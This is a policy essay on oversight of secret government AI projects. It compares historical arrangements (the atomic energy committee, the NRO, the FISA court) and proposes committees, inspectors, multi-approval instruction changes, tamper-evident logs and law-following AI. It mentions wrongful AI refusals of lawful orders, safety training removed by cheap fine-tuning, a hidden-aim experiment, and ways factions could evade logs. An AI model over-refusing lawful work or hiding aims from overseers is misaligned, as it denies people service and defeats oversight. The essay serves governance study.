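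Refusals are not yet reliable. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents by training it further on only ten harmful examples. Laboratories have since improved their safeguards, but whoever holds a model's weights can still retrain it. A faction inside the laboratory could do this directly. A faction in the Pentagon would need the weights or the company's help, which is one reason it matters whether the Defense Production Act lets a president force a laboratory to retrain a model.

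Refusals can also be wrong, as Claude's were at the CDC. A model cautious enough to refuse to help with a plot may also refuse an unusual but lawful order in an emergency.

Somebody also has to decide what the model should refuse, and at present that is mainly the laboratory. The Pentagon's complaint that nobody elected Anthropic's leaders applies here too, and a laboratory could write an exception for itself.

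The government could write the rules instead and tell the model to refuse unlawful orders, but somebody would have to tell it what the law was. If the Justice Department had done so in 2002, the model would have received John Yoo's opinions and approved the surveillance. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the department's Office of Legal Counsel needs reform so that biased opinions can't justify harmful uses of AI.

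Congress has the best claim to set the rules, but it hasn't done so, and the military would probably want the power to override them. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask how much the armed forces should use AI with built-in legal limits that commanders cannot easily override, and how to stop an enemy from exploiting those limits. If a model always refused to attack a building marked as a hospital, an enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. An override would solve that problem, but a faction in command could also use it.

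## Which arrangements keep several principals in control?

If a commander can switch off an AI model's legal limits, it is safer to require a second person's agreement. The same is true of most powers over a secret project, but dividing them can fail in two ways. The principals may be unable to agree, which leaves the laboratory to do as it likes, or one faction may control all the principals, so that power is not really divided. The United States has had both problems before, with nuclear weapons, spy satellites and wiretaps.

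### The atomic energy system

In October 1945 President Truman's administration backed a War Department bill to put atomic energy under a powerful commission with close military ties, whose members the president could not easily dismiss. Truman soon privately withdrew his support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. The act he signed in August 1946 divided control among several bodies.

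The five civilian members of the Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants and ran the weapons laboratories through contractors such as the University of California. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them. He also had to approve the production of bombs at least once a year. The commission had to consult the armed forces' Military Liaison Committee on military matters. If the committee's officers thought a decision would harm defence, they could appeal to the secretary of war or of the navy, who could take the matter to the president for a final ruling. In 1948 the military asked for custody of the finished bombs, and Truman refused.

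Congress oversaw atomic energy through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives, with at most five of each from the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Every bill on atomic energy went to this committee, and its members settled differences between the House and Senate versions. Apart from the spending committees, no other committee had much say, whereas a secret AI model today could fall under ten committees.

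The committee was passive for its first three years and then became very assertive. In 1954 Congress extended the committee's right to information to cover the Defense Department's atomic work. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, withheld some information because he also gave the president confidential advice. The committee fought him, and in 1958 he turned down another term. The committee approved his successor, John McCone, only after he assured members that he shared their view of how to run the commission.

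Access to information mattered more than seniority. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He joined the Joint Committee in 1971 after the military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where the overseas weapons were.

His story also shows the system's main fault, that members outside the committee knew very little. In a 1961 study of the committee, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal found that Congress usually received one finished proposal rather than several to choose from. They thought the committee's defining feature was its "positive sense of mission" about developing atomic energy. It ignored presidents' budget limits and pressed for projects they opposed.

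The committee also helped make the decisions it was supposed to check, and people who have shared in a decision have less reason to criticise it later. Representative Craig Hosmer, a member, complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which policies were the committee's to decide and which were the commission's. Symington was shocked at how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear submarine programme, had within the committee.

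By the 1970s many people worried about the safety of nuclear power plants, which the commission both promoted and regulated. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". In 1977 Congress abolished the committee too, with President Carter's approval (U.S. Congress, 1977).

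The system avoided paralysis well because the president could settle military disputes and the committee usually spoke for both chambers. It was worse at keeping the principals independent of each other. No president captured the system, but the committee and the agency it oversaw came to share the same goals, and critics of nuclear power had nowhere to take their objections until other committees began taking over the first committee's work.

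From 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission had to submit some decisions to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, including plans to share atomic data with other countries, and wait 30 days. The committee's power to block such decisions rested on the legislative veto, which the Supreme Court struck down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so Congress could not copy the whole arrangement now. It can still require an agency to wait before acting, but it must pass a new law to stop the agency.

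The right to information is also weaker than it looks. The House and Senate intelligence committees have had the same "fully and currently informed" wording since the 1970s, yet most of their members were not briefed on the NSA's surveillance programme in 2001. The Joint Committee's power came partly from its forceful members and from presidents who did not resist them.

### How the CIA and the Air Force shared spy satellites

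The dispute that drove Itek to change customers ended with a written settlement on 11 August 1965. The CIA's *Agreement for Reorganization of the National Reconnaissance Program* (1965) bears the names of Cyrus Vance, the deputy defence secretary, and William Raborn, the director of central intelligence.

It set up an executive committee of Vance, Raborn and the president's science adviser, which approved the programme's budget and decided which agency would develop each system. The director of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) ran the programme and attended the meetings but had no vote. If the three could not agree, the defence secretary would join them and decide. A draft in the CIA's files had a committee of only Vance and Raborn, which would have needed outside help to settle every disagreement.

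Other clauses gave each side a stake in the programme. The defence secretary chose the NRO's director, and the intelligence director chose the deputy. Staff came from several agencies but owed their loyalty to the NRO while they worked there. The NRO's director could demand full information from every department, something the CIA had not given him in 1964. The committee had to give both the CIA and the Defense Department enough money to keep designing new sensors, so the government did not come to depend on one team.

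The arrangement gave the contractors one customer without forcing the agencies to merge. The committee still argued, most seriously about whether to replace film with electronic images, but there was a way to settle its disputes. President Nixon had to decide that one in 1971.

It offered no protection against a united executive, because all its members worked for the president and Congress had no part in it. The government did not admit that the NRO existed until 1992. Two years later, senators on the Intelligence Committee complained that the NRO had never made clear to them the full price of its new headquarters, more than $300 million.

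A similar committee would help with the confusion of 2026. The Super Intelligence Force can only recommend, and it has no rule for deadlocks. The new committee would instead require the defence secretary, the intelligence director and the commerce secretary to vote before any of them excluded a laboratory or restricted a model, and the president would name someone to break ties. Under that rule, Commerce would have been much less likely to accidentally cut off part of the NSA from Mythos 5. The laboratories would get a single answer but could no longer look for a friendlier office. Each department would also have to give up a power it can now use alone, and the commerce secretary would probably be the most reluctant.

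### The surveillance court

The chief justice picks the 11 federal judges of the FISA court, who serve for up to seven years alongside their ordinary work. One judge reviews each application and usually hears only from the government. In an emergency the attorney general can start a wiretap immediately, but must apply to the court within seven days.

The president cannot dismiss the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, so they are more independent than any inspector in his own branch. But the court rejected only 11 of about 33,900 applications from 1979 to 2012, which led critics to call it a rubber stamp. The criticism is partly unfair because that count leaves out applications that changed during review. The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate in 2013 that about a quarter of the matters it had handled over three months had changed substantially after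 its questions.

But the judges depend on the government for their facts. Under the court's 2006 order on telephone records, NSA analysts could search only for numbers they had good reason to suspect. In 2009 the agency admitted that it had been checking new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, who had advised Trump's 2016 campaign. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to offer another view in important cases.

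A president can also avoid the court, as George W. Bush did with his surveillance programme in 2001. After that programme became public, one telephone company insisted on a court order. An AI laboratory could do the same before changing a model for secret use against people inside the country. A court like this sacrifices little secrecy, and with an emergency rule it causes little delay, but it needs a contractor willing to refuse to act without an order.

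### A joint committee for AI

Several senators want a single committee for AI. Two Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján, called for one on 9 and 24 September 2026 respectively, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. In November, John Hickenlooper urged both candidates for Democratic leader to support the idea. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) proposes a joint committee with the House because of the danger of AI that automates AI research.

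Luján promised that his committee would "complement, not displace" the existing ones. That would make it easier to create but probably less useful. Clinton and his colleagues found that Congress tended to have less influence when more committees were involved, so a panel that only held hearings could make the problem slightly worse. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was strong because it took the subject away from other committees.

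Some Senate committee leaders, like some in the House, don't want to lose control of AI policy. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his and other committees "makes no sense", according to an Associated Press story published by WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details of the proposed select committee first, and Bernie Sanders did not endorse it. Past working groups are also discouraging, since they produced road maps but no major bills, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

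One compromise would be to give a joint committee access to the secret information but leave legislation with the existing committees. Its members could come from the committees that already deal with AI and keep their other seats. Many of the atomic committee's members came from Armed Services and Foreign Relations in the same way. The joint committee would have a legal right to test results, contracts and access lists. To avoid the atomic committee's fate, its members could serve limited terms and report regularly to the rest of Congress.

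Such a committee would raise the number of members who know the secrets from eight to perhaps 18, plus about 20 staff. That is a real drawback, though the number is small compared with the thousands of people whom officials cleared for the NSA's surveillance programme. Too much secrecy is also harmful. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame the failure of earlier AI bills partly on nine private forums that Chuck Schumer held for senators and technology executives. A joint committee could hold its hearings on legislation in public and close only those on secret programmes.

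The committee would not slow any project down, since it could not veto anything, but the White House would oppose it. Its worst weakness is party loyalty. The atomic committee never worked in a Congress where different parties controlled the two chambers, and a committee led by the president's own party might not scrutinize projects closely.

### A legal basis for the testing centre

The White House could silence CAISI, now called CAISSI, with an instruction because Congress had never set out its duties in law. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would write them into law and authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times the centre's current budget, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

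A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but the president could still dismiss its director. To prevent another order like the one in June, Congress would also have to require the centre to publish its scores, or at least to send them to several committees within a fixed time. Congress would then have information that did not depend on the NSA, whose director both sets the threshold for "covered" models and applies it.

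To address that second problem, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's tests, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres take no money from the developers they would assess, but they depend on the Pentagon, so they are better protected against pressure from developers than from the defence secretary. The federation admits that the extra step takes time, but argues that the delay is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff.

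Two public testers could disagree, and a laboratory would cite the more favorable result. The law should therefore specify which tester's result counts for each decision. It should not let either tester block a release merely by taking too long, because companies would be right to object.

David Sacks and others who think testing slows companies down would oppose a stronger centre. The proposal may also lose support because the same draft would block, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Saxena reports that this provision draws the most opposition. Obernolte said in September that Congress could recombine the separate bills for a vote in December.

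### Inspectors whose reports outlast them

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot stop a president from dismissing the heads of a new inspection agency, but it can try to protect the inspections. A law could give a team with security clearances the right to enter a laboratory, examine a model's weights and training records, and send each report on the same day to the Pentagon, CAISSI and a committee in each chamber. A president who dismissed the chief inspector could not recall reports already sent. Access to the weights matters because, in the Anthropic experiment on hidden aims, the one team without it failed to find the model's hidden aim.

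Congress could also use the GAO, whose head the president cannot dismiss alone. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so the GAO could inspect a laboratory and report on it but could not order it to stop training a model.

Having both the GAO and an executive inspector oversee a laboratory would make it harder for the laboratory to buy silence, for the reasons Laffont and Martimort gave. Inspectors can also become too friendly with the people they inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and it limits how long each one stays.

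Inspectors who only report cannot cause paralysis. They can waste a laboratory's time, so one joint inspection would be better than a separate one for every agency. They could also leak model weights or trade secrets, so the laboratories would have good reason to demand strict vetting. The White House would probably object that the inspectors interfere with the president's control of a military project.

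### Several approvals for a change to the model

A model's instructions are the written rules about whom it should obey and what it should refuse, together with the training that teaches it to follow them. If one person can change these instructions secretly, a faction needs to win over only that person. Changes could therefore require approval from several bodies, much as the Air Force requires two officers to launch a nuclear missile.

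The number of approvals needed determines which failure is more likely, blocking a good change or approving a harmful one. As an invented example, suppose four bodies must consider each change and decide independently, and each approves 90 per cent of good changes and 20 per cent of harmful ones.

| Approvals needed out of four | Chance that a good change passes | Chance that a harmful change passes |
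|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 18% |
| 1 | 99.99% | 59% |

If all four bodies must agree, the project loses a third of its good changes, including some that would make the model safer. Requiring three approvals looks much better, but if three of the bodies answer to the president, any harmful change he wants will pass. The rule therefore needs at least one approval from a body he doesn't control, and few bodies qualify. The missile officers have the same limitation, since two of them can stop a rogue colleague but not a president who orders a launch.

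A congressional committee can't hold the outside vote, because that would be a legislative veto. Judges can approve searches and settle legal disputes, but they probably have no power to approve a model's general instructions. That leaves the laboratory, which already has the technical ability to refuse. The Pentagon rejected this arrangement when Anthropic proposed limits on Claude's use. The Pentagon might accept half of the arrangement, since Trump's June memorandum already requires protection against companies that secretly alter their models. A shared rule would apply the same protection to changes that officials want.

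Engineers change models constantly, so the rule should cover only changes to whom the model obeys, what it refuses and what it records. For emergencies, Congress could copy the surveillance court's rule, letting an agency make an urgent change immediately but requiring it to restore the old instructions after seven days unless the other bodies had approved the change. Seven days is a long time to leave a faction in control of a powerful model, so some changes, such as making it loyal to a named person, should have no emergency route.

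### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A cheaper safeguard is a record of every important order to the model and every change to its instructions. An ordinary log is easy to edit, but edits can be detected if the system calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry together with the hash of the entry before it. If someone later alters the tenth entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. The editor could recalculate them all, but the latest hash would then differ from any copies other people already hold.

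Web browsers rely on a similar system. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued false certificates for Google. Browser makers now require companies like DigiNotar to record their certificates in public logs, so that a website's owner can spot a false one.

A secret project could use the method without publishing its log. A hash of the log reveals practically nothing about the entries, so the Pentagon could give one to a court clerk and a joint committee every day. An inspector who later obtained the log could use the hashes to check that nobody had changed it.

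The log cannot cause paralysis because it never stops anything, but it is also the weakest protection against a faction. It doesn't show that an entry was true, and a faction might give its orders to a second copy of the model with no log. Somebody must also be allowed to read the log. Agencies may resist because foreign spies would want a complete record of a secret project, and from January a House committee would want it too and could subpoena it.

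### AI that obeys the law

The most ambitious proposal would build part of the check into the AI system. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers AI agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. It argues that companies should design these agents to refuse illegal actions, even when the people they work for would benefit. The idea comes partly from the law of agency. An employee who commits fraud on his employer's orders is still responsible for it, which stops employers from using their staff to break the law with impunity. AI agents currently have no such responsibility, so O'Keefe and colleagues want obedience to the law built into their design.

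This proposal would give neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic everything it wanted. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", which on paper is the same limit the proposal sets. But under the Pentagon's clause, the department's own lawyers decide what is lawful, whereas a law-following model would judge for itself and might refuse. Anthropic's leaders feared kinds of surveillance that existing law may allow, and a law-following model would carry out any that are legal.

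The model also needs an interpretation of the law. If it used the Justice Department's interpretation, it would have accepted John Yoo's opinions in 2001. If it instead predicted how the courts would rule, it might well have objected to the wiretapping. Such predictions are much less reliable for secret programmes, where courts have ruled on very little.

Many laws don't fit AI systems well. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when one person takes them but harmful when a fast AI system takes them on a huge scale. Many crimes also depend on intent, and it is unclear what an AI system intends. A model that followed every current law could therefore still help a faction.

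Law-following AI is less prone to paralysis than the other safeguards because no committee has to meet. It can refuse anyone's order within seconds, but some refusals will be wrong. Any override for the armed forces would need the same shared approvals as other changes to the model's instructions. The laboratories might object less, since the rule would give them a public standard to cite when customers complained.

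O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call law-following AI only a "plausibly desirable" form of AI. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want officials to verify that agents will obey the law, even when someone tells them not to, before giving them government power. CAISI would be the obvious office to run that test if Congress gave it a legal basis.
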